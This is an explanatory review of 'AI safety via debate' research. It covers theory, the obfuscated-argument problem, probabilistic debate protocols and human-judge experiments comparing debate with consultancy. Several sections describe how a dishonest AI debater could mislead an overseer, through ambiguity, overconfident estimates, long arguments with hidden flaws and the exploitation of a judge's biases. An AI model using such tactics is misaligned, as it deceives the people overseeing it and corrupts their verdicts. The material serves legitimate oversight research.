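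The test would also have to be large. If lay judges are right 75% of the time and trained judges 80%, an 80% chance of detecting the difference requires roughly 1,100 independent verdicts from each group. Detecting a ten-point gap would require about 250 from each.

None of the closest studies compares expert and lay judges on the same pairs of arguments with known correct answers. Wachsmuth and colleagues had no answer key and never asked their experts to choose between two arguments. The court studies used real disputes without known answers. Spamann and Klöhn used identical materials, but tested the influence of law and sympathy rather than accuracy about facts. Among the debate experiments with known answers, Michael and colleagues used trained judges and earlier reading-comprehension studies by Parrish and colleagues used crowd workers, but the debates also differed.

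## Why might the more convincing argument be the true one?

A judge who always prefers the more detailed argument does no better than chance once advocates on both sides have learned to add detail. Proposals for debate depend on the true side having an advantage that a skilled liar can't copy. Irving and colleagues think it comes from the exchange between the debaters, because someone defending a false answer has to keep a whole story consistent, while the opponent only has to show one flaw in it.

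### The premises

This reasoning needs four premises:

1. A case for a false answer contains a flaw, meaning a false statement or a step that doesn't follow.
2. The opponent can find the flaw.
3. The judge can recognise the flaw once the opponent points it out.
4. The judge can also tell when an opponent is inventing a flaw in a sound case.

If all four hold, a strong enough opponent beats a debater who defends a false answer but not one who defends the true answer. Training that rewards only winning should then produce debaters that tell the truth. The rules let both debaters give the same answer, so neither has to lie.

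Irving and colleagues illustrate this with a game about a hidden photograph of a cat or a dog. Alice says, truthfully, that the centre of a small rectangle is the cat's green eye. Bob claims that the animal is a dog and that the green is a blade of grass. Alice replies that grass would also show green at the top or bottom of the rectangle. Bob now needs another lie that fits both his first lie and the rest of the picture. Eventually they disagree about a single pixel, and Alice reveals it. The researchers played this game informally and found it extremely difficult to lie, but people may be slower than an AI system at inventing consistent details.

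A false argument has a definite flaw only if the liar commits to a specific claim. Irving and colleagues showed this in 2018 with two AI players debating which handwritten digit an image showed. One argued for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one, and they took turns revealing pixels, six in total, to a judge. The judge was a small neural network trained to recognise digits from random pixels. Given six random pixels, it identified the right digit 59.4% of the time. When the players chose the pixels and the liar had to name a digit in advance, the honest player won on 88.9% of images. When any wrong guess by the judge counted as a win for the liar, the liar could switch to whichever wrong digit suited the revealed pixels, and the honest player won on only 74.4%.

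Debaters can also avoid committing to a claim by being ambiguous. In debates between people, Barnes and Christiano (2020, *Debate update*) found that a dishonest debater could say something ambiguous early on and later choose whichever meaning was convenient. For AI debaters, they propose cross-examination. The system saves a copy of the debater each time it makes a statement, and the opponent can question that copy later. The copy has no information about which part of the argument the debate went on to examine, so a dishonest debater must either settle every detail in advance, which gives the opponent something to attack, or risk contradicting itself.

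The scoring can also favour a liar. Suppose a claim has a 98% chance of being true. The honest debater says 98%, and the liar says 99.99%. If the judge picks the debater whose estimate turns out to be closer, the liar wins 98% of the time. Barnes and Christiano instead use a scoring rule that heavily penalises confident mistakes, which gives the honest estimate the better average score.

### The analogy with computation

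Irving and colleagues support their argument with an analogy from complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time and memory a computer needs to solve them. They replace the human judge with a fast algorithm that never makes mistakes. Alone, this judge can solve only problems that are quick to solve. If an AI system supplies a solution, the judge can also handle problems whose solutions are quick to check, such as a sudoku. If two systems debate over many rounds and both play perfectly, the judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes.

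One of their examples is counting prime numbers. Suppose Alice says that there are 173 primes below 1,024, when there are really 172. Testing every number would take the judge too long, so Alice has to say how many of the primes are in each half of the range. If her two figures don't add up to 173, the judge sees the mistake immediately. If they do, at least one figure is wrong, and her opponent, Bob, says which. Alice splits that half in two, and they continue in the same way. After ten rounds they disagree about a single number, so the judge only has to do ten additions and check whether that number is prime. For a range of about a billion numbers, thirty rounds would be enough.

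The judge sees only one path through a very large argument, but that path is informative because Bob knows the correct count for every range and can always steer towards the error. The result therefore assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power, and that the judge never errs on a small question and has no opinion about the large one.

Irving and colleagues describe the result only as an analogy. They infer that if judges are capable enough, only the debaters' abilities limit what debate can achieve, but they leave open whether people are that capable. Counting also suits the method unusually well, because a wrong total must come from a wrong part. Many real judgements combine several lines of weak evidence, and Irving and colleagues aren't sure that challenging one line at a time gives the right result in those cases.

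Later work dropped the assumption of unlimited computing. In the protocols of *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), the side arguing for the correct answer has the higher expected payoff even when its computing time is limited. However, the debaters have to write out the entire argument in a form that a person could judge. For a large piece of software, that would mean explaining how and why every part works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance.

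### Are people better at judging arguments than at making them?

The psychological case for debate starts from Mercier and Sperber's theory that reasoning evolved mainly for producing and evaluating arguments (*Why do humans reason?*, 2011). People depend on what others tell them but risk being misled. An argument lets a listener check a message from someone she doesn't fully trust, because she can see whether the conclusion follows from things she already believes.

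Mercier argues in *The Argumentative Theory* (2016) that this explains why people reason so differently when they produce arguments and when they evaluate them. When they produce arguments, they are biased and lazy. They look for points on their own side and don't try to anticipate objections, since they can wait to hear which ones come up. When they evaluate other people's arguments, they are demanding but fairly objective, especially if they disagree with the conclusion. Some of this ability to evaluate arguments appears early. In one experiment, three-year-olds tended to believe a character who said a dog had gone one way "because I've seen him go in this direction" over one whose reason merely repeated the claim.

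Debate would have people judge arguments, which they do better than searching for them, and leave the one-sided search to the AI systems. Mercier and Sperber, quoted in *Mandevillian intelligence*, describe a similar division of labour among people. They argue that a group solves problems more efficiently if each member looks mostly for arguments for one solution and lets the others test them.

Some of the best evidence comes from the Wason selection task. Four cards show A, K, 4 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. Which cards must you turn over to test the rule that a card with an A has a 4 on the back? The answer is A and 7. Many people choose the 4, but nothing on the back of that card could break the rule. According to *Due deference to denialism*, about 10% of people solve such puzzles alone, and about 70% do after discussing them in a group. Someone who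 has understood why the 7 matters can explain it, and the others can check the explanation.

Confidence alone doesn't seem to explain why correct answers spread. *Why does peer instruction benefit student learning?* looked at pairs of students who discussed a question after giving different answers. The odds of keeping an initial answer were 4.48 times as high for students who were right as for students who were wrong, after allowing for both partners' confidence. An increase of that size would raise a 50% chance of keeping an answer to about 82%. But students who were right may also have known more in ways their confidence ratings missed, so the discussion may not explain the whole effect.

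These findings apply most clearly when someone can prove the answer. *The potential for effective reasoning guides children's preference for small group discussion* reports that groups settle on the correct answer when their members share the concepts needed to prove an answer right or wrong. The card puzzle meets this condition, but many questions that people want AI systems to answer don't. *Thinking together* offers some evidence from less clear-cut problems, citing studies in which discussion improved lie detection, forecasts of political events and medical diagnoses.

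The judge's existing beliefs also matter. As *Obstacles to the spread of unintuitive beliefs* explains, people are more likely to reject a claim the more it conflicts with what they already believe, although a good argument can overcome this. Mercier notes that people with strong opinions tend to think up objections to an inconclusive argument. If the speaker can't reply, these people may end up more confident in their original view. A judge who reads a finished transcript and can't ask questions is at risk of this.

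The speakers in these studies were also very unlike trained AI debaters. Any skill human listeners have at catching bad arguments comes from dealing with human speakers, who make little effort to prepare for objections. Training rewards an AI debater for preparing thoroughly, whichever side it defends. The group experiments mostly involved people who wanted to find the right answer, so they provide little evidence of how well listeners resist someone who has practised misleading them.

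### A simple model of the truth advantage

The following model is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented. Suppose each debater has a level of skill, which covers everything that wins verdicts apart from being right. Call it s₁ for the true side and s₂ for the false side. The true side also gets a bonus t, the truth advantage. The chance that the true side wins is the logistic function of t + s₁ − s₂:

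P(true side wins) = 1 / (1 + e^−(t + s₁ − s₂))

This is the Bradley–Terry model with a bonus, t, for being right. If t is 0.8 and the debaters are equally skilled, the true side wins 69% of the time, compared with 50% if being right made no difference. If the debater on the false side is more skilled by 0.8, the true side's chance falls to 50%, and if the difference is 1.6, it falls to 31%.

If both debaters improve by the same amount, the difference between their skills stays the same, and the true side still wins 69% of the time. This is one reason to use two copies of the same model as debaters. Consultancy has no second debater to offset the first one's improvement. We can model this by giving the missing opponent a skill of 0 and tossing a coin to decide which answer the consultant defends. If the consultant has skill s, the log-odds that the judge chooses the true answer are 0.8 + s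 when the consultant defends it and 0.8 − s when the consultant opposes it.

| Skill of each debater, or of the consultant | Judge accuracy, debate | Judge accuracy, consultancy | Consultant's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69% | 69% | 50% |
| 1 | 69% | 65% | 70% |
| 2 | 69% | 59% | 86% |
| 3 | 69% | 54% | 94% |

As the consultant improves, he wins more often and the judge becomes less accurate. Khan and colleagues found the same pattern in their consultancy experiments with a model judge.

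The model assumes that the truth advantage, t, stays the same as skill increases, which is what supporters and critics of debate disagree about. More skilled debaters might be better at finding flaws, which would raise t, or at hiding them, which would lower it. The model also leaves out the possibility that the judge becomes more suspicious of a consultant she knows to be skilled.

The effect of a 69% win rate on training depends on how the judge's errors are distributed. If they are random, so that the true side has a 69% chance of winning on every question, a debater always has a better chance of winning by defending the true answer. Training can then teach it to be honest, although the wrong verdicts, nearly a third of the total, will slow the process. But the errors could also be systematic, with the judge always choosing the true answer on 69% of questions and always choosing the false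 one on the rest. Her accuracy would be the same, but training would teach the debaters to give false answers to 31% of questions.

### When nobody can find the flaw

Barnes and Christiano ran their debates on physics questions and fixed several problems, such as evasive answers, by changing the rules. But a dishonest debater could still often build an argument containing a fatal error that neither debater could locate. Barnes and Christiano called this an obfuscated argument, and it undermines the premise that the opponent can find the flaw.

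A simple example uses RSA-2048, an enormous number. A quick test shows that it is the product of smaller numbers, but finding them would take an impractical amount of computing. A liar claims that it is prime, arguing that it has no prime factor below some value X and none above X. The honest debater knows that at least one of these statements is false, but he can't say which, because being able to do so reliably would let him find the factors. The liar can split his claim into smaller and smaller ranges, and almost every range the judge checks will contain no factor.

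The liar can also make the same complaint, saying that the honest debater's proof must contain a mistake, though he isn't sure where. Barnes and Christiano think a judge could learn to reject this particular trick, because the honest proof is visibly much simpler than the search for factors. They found no such difference in the physics debates.

Their recipe for an obfuscated argument starts with the answer the debater has to defend. He looks for a relevant claim that is probably true if his answer is right and has about a 50% chance of being true if his answer is wrong. The claim has to be substantial enough to support his answer and sound like something an honest debater would say. He defends this claim in the same way, and repeats the process many times. By the end he has probably introduced several false claims, but he doesn't know which ones are false, so his opponent can't find out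 from him.

Suppose two debates are each about an argument with 1,000 steps. The honest argument has no mistakes, and the obfuscated one has a single fatal mistake. In both debates, one side says that the argument is sound, and the other says that it must contain an error somewhere. A step chosen at random will always be correct in the honest argument and will be correct 99.9% of the time in the obfuscated one. The judge would have to check 500 steps to have an even chance of finding the mistake.

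A judge can't distrust an argument just because it is long, since honest arguments can be long too. Two honest arguments that Barnes and Christiano set out for comparison already contained 20 or 30 statements, with much of the argument still unexamined. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident to decide in favour of the honest side at the end of a branch. An expert may know the answer from experience, using concepts that a lay judge doesn't have. Her explanation to a lay judge may be much longer than her own reasoning, with many more places where an error could go unnoticed.

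Barnes and Christiano conclude that debate can be trusted only when the argument is small enough that a random search would find a flaw, or robust enough that it would take many flaws to make it wrong. They believe that many important decisions depend on arguments that are neither.

### Debating with probabilities

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, offers a partial solution. Bob says how likely each part of Alice's argument is to be true, instead of having to find the flaw.

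1. Alice, the prover, gives an answer, and Bob, the estimator, gives the probability that it is correct.
2. Alice breaks her argument into a few subclaims, and Bob assigns probabilities to them.
3. Alice picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low.
4. They repeat this with the subclaim she picked, until they reach one that a person can judge directly.

At each stage, the scoring compares Bob's earlier probability with the one his new probabilities imply. At the end, it compares his probability with the person's answer. When the two differ, Alice gains if she predicted the direction of the difference and loses if she predicted the wrong direction.

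Suppose Alice's argument has ten subclaims, one of them is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob gives each a 90% chance of being true. Alice picks one and says his figure is too low. Nine times out of ten the subclaim is true and she gains 0.1, but one time in ten it is false and she loses 0.9, so on average she gains nothing. Her average gain is also zero if she says the figure is too high. She can't do better because she doesn't know where the flaw is either.

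But Bob can use the same tactic against a true argument. If the conclusion needs all ten subclaims and all ten are true, he can give each a 90% chance and insist that exactly one of them is false. He then denies a true conclusion even though his probability for each subclaim is only ten percentage points too low. To prevent this, Brown-Cohen and colleagues require honest arguments to be stable, which means that if each subclaim has at most a small chance ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most ρ times that chance of being wrong. The ten-subclaim argument above has a ρ of 10.

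Arguments with plenty of spare evidence do better. Suppose an argument concludes that most studies of a drug find that it works, and two thirds of them do. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to change the conclusion, so ρ is 4. The number of debates needed before training gets a useful signal grows roughly as ρ^d, where d is the number of layers of subclaims. Ignoring constant factors, three layers would take 64 debates when ρ is 4 and 1,000 when ρ is 10.

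Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two main results. First, an honest Alice who has a stable argument and knows the answer to every subclaim can earn a positive reward whatever Bob does. Second, for any dishonest Alice, some Bob can keep her average reward low without using much more computing than she does, as long as she splits each claim into only a few parts. The definition of stability in an earlier preprint caused an error in the main theorem, which the July 2026 version corrects.

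The new protocol doesn't let a judge distinguish a fragile honest argument from an obfuscated one, as Barnes and Christiano had wanted. Alice tends to lose with either. Rejecting both is safer than accepting both, but some correct answers then lose even when both debaters know they are correct. This can easily happen with mathematical proofs, since one bad step can ruin them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could prove mathematical claims in a form that a computer can check, and use the protocol for claims that depend on evidence.

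The proof also shows only that a suitable Bob exists. The procedure that constructs him requires the correct answers, so nobody could use it in practice. Ordinary training might not produce him either. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave experiments with language models to future work.

### When the judge is wrong

Every version of debate ends with a person answering a small question, and she may answer it wrongly. If her errors are systematic, debaters can learn to exploit them. For example, if she always believes claims that sound optimistic, a debater can steer the debate towards a false claim that sounds optimistic.

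In May 2025 Irving proposed a way to tolerate some of these errors. He assumes that the judge is wrong on at most a small fraction ε of questions, although nobody knows which ones. He therefore lets Bob overwrite the judge's answers on up to that fraction of questions. If there are 10,000 possible questions and ε is 1%, Bob may overwrite 100 answers, and he will choose the changes that do the most damage to Alice's argument. Alice can then win only with an argument that doesn't depend on any small set of the judge's answers.

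The right value of ε is hard to know. Researchers can measure a judge's error rate only on questions with known answers, but people need debate for the other questions. Teams of experts could roughly estimate the error rate by spending much longer on a sample of questions. Developers could instead raise ε until debate stopped producing useful answers and then lower it slightly, but the resulting value may be too small to protect against the judge's errors.

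Too large a value also defeats honest arguments. If a conclusion depends on only 50 of those 10,000 answers, Bob can overwrite all 50, and Alice can't win even when she is right.

A judge's error rate also depends on which questions are counted. She might be wrong about only 1% of the questions people normally ask her, but trained debaters could raise strange questions that nobody normally asks, and she might be wrong about most of those. Her low error rate on ordinary questions would then be almost useless for predicting her accuracy in those debates.

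### Testing the judges

Mathematics can't show how well people judge, so Irving and Askell (2019) argue in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* that researchers have to find out by experiment. They describe debate as an amplifier. A judge who can follow an argument she couldn't have thought of herself, and who corrects her biases when someone points them out, could reach better conclusions than she would alone (t is positive in the model above). If a judge instead welcomes anything that supports her biases, debaters would learn to supply it, and she could reach worse conclusions than she would alone (t is negative).

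Irving and Askell suspect that a threshold of ability separates these two outcomes, but they call this an intuition. The threshold might vary so much between questions that a judge who is good enough for one is not good enough for the next.

In 2019 AI systems couldn't yet debate in natural language, so Irving and Askell proposed having people play the debaters. The questions would need known answers and plausible wrong ones, and the debaters would have to know more about them than the judge. The full argument should be too long for one debater to write out, but the judge must be able to check some of the facts. The judge also mustn't be able to spot the liar from human habits such as hesitation. In the photograph game, for example, the judge could ask both debaters to name as many details as possible in 15 seconds, which would expose a human liar but perhaps not an AI one.

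The researchers also tried a few informal debates about theoretical computer science. In one, the lay judge sided with the liar because she had misunderstood the question. The honest debater didn't know what she was thinking, so he never corrected her. In the next debate, the researchers let the judge ask questions throughout. The misunderstanding doesn't clearly fall under any of the four premises, because it arose before either debater made an argument.

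Even if the honest side wins most debates in an experiment, the liars may have been bad at lying. Experts in a subject usually have little practice at defending an answer they know is wrong. Irving and Askell therefore want experiments to test whether the best available strategy is honest. They would train debaters, let them practise against each other and keep those who win most often. But researchers still couldn't rule out a better way of lying that none of their debaters had found.

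## How often do human judges choose the true side of a debate?

Human judges have picked the correct answer in 58% to 88% of debates, depending on the experiment. In each case, the experimenters asked judges which answer they believed was correct, not who had argued better, and scored their verdicts against the ground truth.

Whether 70% accuracy is a good result depends on how often the judges would have been right without the debate. Random guessing between two answers is right half the time, but many judges can do better without help because they know a little about the subject or can guess from the wording. If they are right 60% of the time before a debate and 70% of the time after it, their accuracy has risen by 10 percentage points, rather than the 20 suggested by a comparison with random guessing.

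Comparing debate with consultancy, where the judge hears from a single well-informed adviser, shows how much the opponent adds. Whether the judge could see the source text also matters, because a judge who can look up the answer has less need for advocates.

Even an excellent judge wouldn't score 100%, because some questions are ambiguous and some answer keys are wrong. Michael and colleagues put the realistic maximum for their questions at about 92.5%. Small samples also make measured accuracy uncertain. If judges' true accuracy is 70%, their score on 100 independent verdicts could easily fall anywhere from 61% to 79%.

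### Judges who could look at the story

The earliest of these experiments used QuALITY, a collection of hard multiple-choice questions about long texts, most of them science fiction stories of about 5,000 words. For *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues hired 14 experienced writers to read the stories and argue for an answer. For each question, one argument supported the correct answer and another supported a tempting wrong one. Each argument had at most 500 characters and up to three quotations. Wrong answers are harder to defend, so writers earned 50 cents for every judge they persuaded to choose a wrong answer and 10 cents for every judge they persuaded to choose a correct one.

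The judges were 194 Mechanical Turk workers, who had 90 seconds to choose an answer with the whole story on the screen. Some saw only the story, some also saw quotations picked by the writers, and some saw the quotations and the arguments. Accuracy was highest with the story and quotations, at 72–74%, compared with 63–70% with the story alone and 68–72% when the arguments were added as well. These are ranges because accuracy varied slightly with the method the researchers had used to pick the wrong answers.

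Nearly a quarter of the workers who answered a survey said they had mistrusted the arguments and chosen to ignore them. These workers were no less accurate than the others.

The debates may have failed to help because the two writers worked independently, so neither responded to the other's argument. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, therefore hired writers to add a counter-argument to each argument. One question was about the main concern of an alien ship. The wrong answer was delivering its passengers unharmed to bounty hunters. The writer defending it argued that bounty hunters typically want their captives unharmed. The counter-argument was that the story never mentions bounty hunters.

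This time the researchers recruited 32 freelancers as judges, favouring people who had worked as teachers, writers or lawyers, and kept the 16 who did best in a pilot. Judges had up to five minutes for each judgement and could abstain. After two rounds of argument, they were right 72.2% of the time and wrong 20.7%. With only the story and the quotations, they were right 74.8% of the time and wrong 17.5%, but the difference was not statistically significant.

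The experiments tested whether arguments add anything to the evidence when the judge can also check the story. Neither shows that debaters are useless to a judge, because the comparison group saw quotations chosen by advocates for both answers, and debaters would supply those quotations in an ordinary debate. In the single-turn study, quotations and arguments together raised accuracy by one to five points compared with the story alone.

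### Judges who could not see the story

Michael and colleagues also used QuALITY, but hid the story from the judge. They chose questions that most people got wrong after 45 seconds with the text but everyone got right with unlimited time. Nineteen people took part as both debaters and judges. Twelve were undergraduates on the New York University debate team, and six were members of the research team.

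Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies. The difference is only just statistically significant. The comparison also isn't perfectly controlled, because the researchers began collecting debates in February 2023 and added consultancies in June, when the group of participants had changed somewhat. Debates were shorter than consultancies, averaging 2.7 rounds compared with 4.0, and revealed less of the story (3.5% compared with 5.8%).

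Debates and consultancies differed more in judges' scores than in their accuracy. On the scale that Michael and colleagues used, a judge who stops immediately and answers 50% scores −1. The average was −0.89 in debates and −1.24 in consultancies. Judges in consultancies picked the right answer in three cases out of four, but long sessions and confident mistakes lowered their scores so much that they would have done better by stopping immediately and answering 50%.

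When GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, replaced the human debaters, debate lost its advantage over consultancy. Judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies. They were right 87% of the time when GPT-4 acted as a consultant for the wrong answer, but only 74% of the time when it defended the correct one. Michael and colleagues suggest that judges could settle the question once they caught the model in a clumsy lie, but could never be fully sure that an honest consultant was right. Human consultants were better liars, deceiving the judge 40% of the time when they defended a wrong answer.

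In 2024 Khan and colleagues got a much better result with copies of GPT-4-Turbo as debaters, using the same kind of question and again hiding the story from the judges. For each turn the model wrote 16 versions of its argument, and a second model picked the one it expected the judge to find most persuasive. An automatic tool marked quotations that matched the story exactly, and judges knew to trust only those.

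The researchers recruited 30 judges and kept 21, selecting them for agreement with each other and for the quality of their written explanations, not for correct answers. These judges made 953 judgements in the test phase. They were right 60% of the time when they saw only the question and the two answers. Their accuracy was 78% with consultancy, in which they heard from one adviser who had read the story but defended the wrong answer half the time. It was 88% with debate, which added an opponent. Most of the improvement therefore came from hearing a single adviser.

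Judges did no better when they could question the debaters between rounds than when they read a finished transcript. Khan and colleagues found this surprising, because questions let a judge steer the debate towards whatever she is unsure about.

"Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers" also tested whether more persuasive debaters help or mislead the judge, but with model judges, mainly GPT-4-Turbo. Debaters with higher Elo ratings gained more from defending the correct answer instead of the wrong one. In debates between two copies of the same debater, the judge was more accurate when the debater was more persuasive. In the simple model of the truth advantage, t therefore grows with skill, at least over the range tested.

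The result may not extend to a debater that has learned to deceive. The debaters had all gone through training that rewards honesty, and the researchers made them more persuasive by choosing among their arguments, without further training.

### Judges who already had an opinion

The judges in the debates that Michael and colleagues ran had not read the stories being debated, so in 91% of the debates the judge began by giving each answer a probability between 45% and 55%. An overseer of a real AI system will often have an opinion before the debate starts, and that opinion may be wrong.

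Rahman and colleagues studied debates about COVID-19, a subject on which many people hold firm opinions. From 650 candidates, they recruited 34 judges with mainstream views about it and 34 with sceptical views. The judges assessed 121 claims that experts had checked against scientific papers, such as that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical ones. One copy of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, argued that the claim was true and another argued that it was false, both citing sources. Judges could question both copies during three rounds.

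Different versions of the paper report different gains. In the version online in October 2025, accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% in 448 debates and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% in 448 consultancies. Many of these sessions involved the same people, so they provide less evidence than 896 separate judges would.

The 15.2% improvement that the abstract reports for judges with mainstream views is the gap between their final accuracy with debate (71.1%) and with consultancy (55.9%), not a gain from before the debate to after it. Debate raised their accuracy by 6.9 points and consultancy lowered it by 7.5, so about half of the gap exists because the lone adviser made them less accurate. Sceptical judges improved with both formats, from 62.0% to 69.0% with debate and from 59.3% to 64.3% with consultancy, and their final accuracy did not differ significantly between the two.

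In Carro and colleagues' experiment on little-known scientific and technological developments, reported in October 2026, each person judged only one debate or consultancy. The researchers first asked each judge about the general topic, for example whether humans have ever developed reliable supersonic aircraft, and then about a specific pair of statements. They wanted roughly equal numbers of judges with true and false beliefs about the general topic, so they randomly removed some judges from any group that was too large.

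In one debate about American policy in the 1970s, the true statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights, and the false one was that it funded research and then concluded such flights weren't viable. The honest debater pointed out that Concorde, a British-French airliner, had entered commercial service in 1976. His opponent replied, "You cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist." The researchers had told judges not to look anything up, so a judge who had never heard of Concorde had to decide which debater was inventing things.

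Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among the 92 people who judged a debate, a statistically significant increase. Among the 80 who took part in a consultancy, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%. Groups of three judges who voted did somewhat better than single judges.

About half of the judges held a false general belief by design, and the researchers had written the false statements to fit that belief, so the starting figure of 41.3% doesn't show how well the public would do on these questions. Judges with the false belief went from 20.0% to 44.4%, and judges with a true one went from 61.7% to 70.2%. Those with the false belief improved more, but at the end they still chose the false statement more often than the true one.

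The final figure, 53 correct answers out of 92, is also hard to distinguish from chance. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 47% to 67%, and random guessing would produce at least 53 correct answers about 9% of the time. The experiment is good evidence that debate moved people towards the truth, but weak evidence that it made them more accurate than chance.

The researchers also tested whether a debate helped people answer a related question. They had 89 other people read a debate on one statement, then asked them about another on the same topic. For instance, someone who had read about the 1970s ban might have to say whether an accident in 2000 happened on a commercial flight or a test flight. These judges were right 58.4% of the time, compared with 50.6% on the question they had answered beforehand. The rise could be due to chance, and the final figure is not clearly different from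 guessing.

The results of the six papers are below. "Without advocates" means accuracy before the judge heard any argument, or the accuracy of judges who heard none.

| Study | Judges | Debaters | Source text | Without advocates | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, one turn | 194 crowd workers | People | Visible for 90 seconds | 63–70%; 72–74% with quotations | – | 68–72% |
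| Parrish and colleagues, two turns | 16 selected freelancers | People | Visible for up to 5 minutes | 74.8% with quotations | – | 72.2% |
| Michael and colleagues | Drawn from 19 participants | People | Hidden | Near 50%, from opening probabilities | 74% | 84% |
| Michael and colleagues | Same group | GPT-4 | Hidden | Near 50%, from opening probabilities | 80% | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues | 21 selected annotators | GPT-4-Turbo | Hidden | 60% | 78% | 88% |
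| Rahman and colleagues | 68 people with known views | GPT-4o | None; debaters cite sources | 63.2% (debate), 61.4% (consultancy) | 60.0% | 70.1% |
| Carro and colleagues, same question | 172 non-experts | Claude Opus 4.5 | None | 41.3% (debate), 51.3% (consultancy) | 48.8% | 57.6% |
| Carro and colleagues, related question | 89 non-experts | Claude Opus 4.5 | None | 50.6% | – | 58.4% |

### Who changes their mind

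Carro and colleagues' two groups started ten points apart, so their final accuracies are not a fair comparison. The table therefore separates judges who started out right from those who started out wrong, both in that experiment and among the judges with mainstream views in the COVID-19 study. The percentages are calculated from the published figures.

| | Right at first, wrong afterwards | Wrong at first, right afterwards |
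|---|---|---|
| Carro and colleagues, debate | 11% (4 of 38) | 35% (19 of 54) |
| Carro and colleagues, consultancy | 44% (18 of 41) | 41% (16 of 39) |
| Rahman and colleagues, mainstream judges, debate | 13% | 43% |
| Rahman and colleagues, mainstream judges, consultancy | 36% | 42% |

A lone adviser corrected mistaken judges about as often as a debate did, but misled far more of the judges who had been right. In these two experiments, then, the opponent helped mainly by keeping judges who were right from being persuaded of a false answer. The exception was the sceptical judges in the COVID-19 study, whose answers changed in much the same way with both formats.

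If the rates from Carro and colleagues held for other groups of judges, debate's advantage over consultancy would be larger when more judges started out right. If 80% started out right, 79% would be right after a debate and 53% after a consultancy. If only 20% started out right, the figures would be 46% and 44%, so having an opponent would make almost no difference. Scalable oversight is meant for hard questions, on which judges may well start out wrong.

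The rates would probably change. Protecting true beliefs can't be the only benefit of an opponent, because judges had almost no beliefs about the hidden stories and were still ten points more accurate with debate than with consultancy in two of the three comparisons.

### Why the results differ

No single explanation can account for the pattern because the experiments differ in so many ways. Some explanations have direct evidence, while others rest only on comparisons between different teams' results.

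Judges who knew nothing about the story gained the most from arguments, and judges who could read it gained nothing. This fits well with the information-asymmetry explanation from Carro and colleagues, who suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks, and less when it has to change an existing belief. They propose this to explain why their model judges gained less than those of Khan and colleagues, but it would also explain the smaller gains among people. It has not yet been properly tested on human judges. In the pilot for the two-turn study, judges answered first without the story and then with it, but Parrish and colleagues used the pilot to select judges and set a time limit, not to measure the effect of access to the story.

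The evidence that quotations matter is better. Adding them to the story raised accuracy in the single-turn experiment, where the researchers assigned workers to see them or not. Khan and colleagues think their result depends on verified quotations. Without them, a dishonest debater could make up a different story in which his answer is correct, and the judge would have no way to tell. The judges in the supersonic debate were in roughly this position, which may be one reason their final accuracy was so low.

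No quotation can prove that a story never mentions bounty hunters. But in a debate, the opponent has every reason to quote a passage that does mention them, so his failure to do so is evidence that no such passage exists. Michael and colleagues found that judges had more trouble believing consultants than debaters, even though the consultants quoted more of the story per round. They suggest that a debater's claim gains credibility when his opponent can't refute it.

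The judges varied widely in skill. In the debates between people, the top half of the judges were each right at least 90% of the time, and the best two made no mistakes in 36 debates. These figures exaggerate the differences in skill, because the judges were ranked by the same results and some of the top ones were lucky. Differences in skill also don't easily explain the early failures, since the two-turn experiment used carefully selected judges and arguments still didn't help them.

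Judges could learn to avoid many of their mistakes. Michael and colleagues examined the roughly 24 debates that ended in a wrong verdict. In 38% of them, the judge overlooked a clear argument from the honest debater, and in 25%, the judge ended the debate after one round, before either side could answer the other. The researchers suggest requiring at least two rounds, but they didn't test this.

The study also tested the effect of debater quality by comparing human debaters with GPT-4. GPT-4 quoted about a third as much of the story per round as people did, and 35% of what it quoted in debates had already been quoted. Judges were six percentage points more accurate with human debaters than with GPT-4 in debate, and six points less accurate in consultancy. This fits the theory, since a better liar should do more harm when nobody opposes them, but either difference could be due to chance. Khan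 and colleagues provide stronger evidence from a tournament with model judges.

Better debaters might also raise accuracy. In 46% of the wrong verdicts after debates between people, the honest debater had failed to use important evidence. Weak arguments from the honest side were also the most common cause of error in Khan and colleagues' study. The dishonest debaters may have missed chances too, but these are much harder to spot, because a researcher would have to invent a better lie and guess whether the judge would have believed it.

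Some questions are less suitable for debate, and Parrish and colleagues found two kinds in their two-turn experiment. On factual questions, the writer arguing for the wrong answer was at a clear disadvantage and had to take facts out of context or lie. On questions of interpretation, such as the mood of a story, both answers were partly defensible and the arguments were about equally convincing. Khan and colleagues used only questions that readers had rated as unambiguous, which may have helped their debaters.

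Harder questions seem to lower judges' accuracy without removing the benefit of debate, though this evidence comes from a model judge. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* reports accuracy of 82.5% with debate and 73.5% with consultancy on easier questions. On harder questions, the figures are 65.7% and 56.7%, so the gap is nine points in both cases.

Longer exchanges don't seem to help judges choose the true side. A second round of arguments didn't help judges in Parrish and colleagues' experiment, and letting judges ask questions didn't help in Khan and colleagues'. None of these experiments used debaters who set out to exploit known human biases, as Liu and colleagues did with their detective stories.

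### Were confident verdicts more often right?

An overseer who knows which verdicts to distrust can send those cases to an expert or discard them. This works only if judges are right more often when they are more confident. A well-calibrated judge, for example, is right 80% of the time when she says she is 80% sure.

The most encouraging results come from Khan and colleagues. When they kept only verdicts given with at least 75% confidence, 65% remained, and 94% of those were correct. It follows that about 77% of the discarded verdicts were also correct, so the judges tended to be underconfident in debates.

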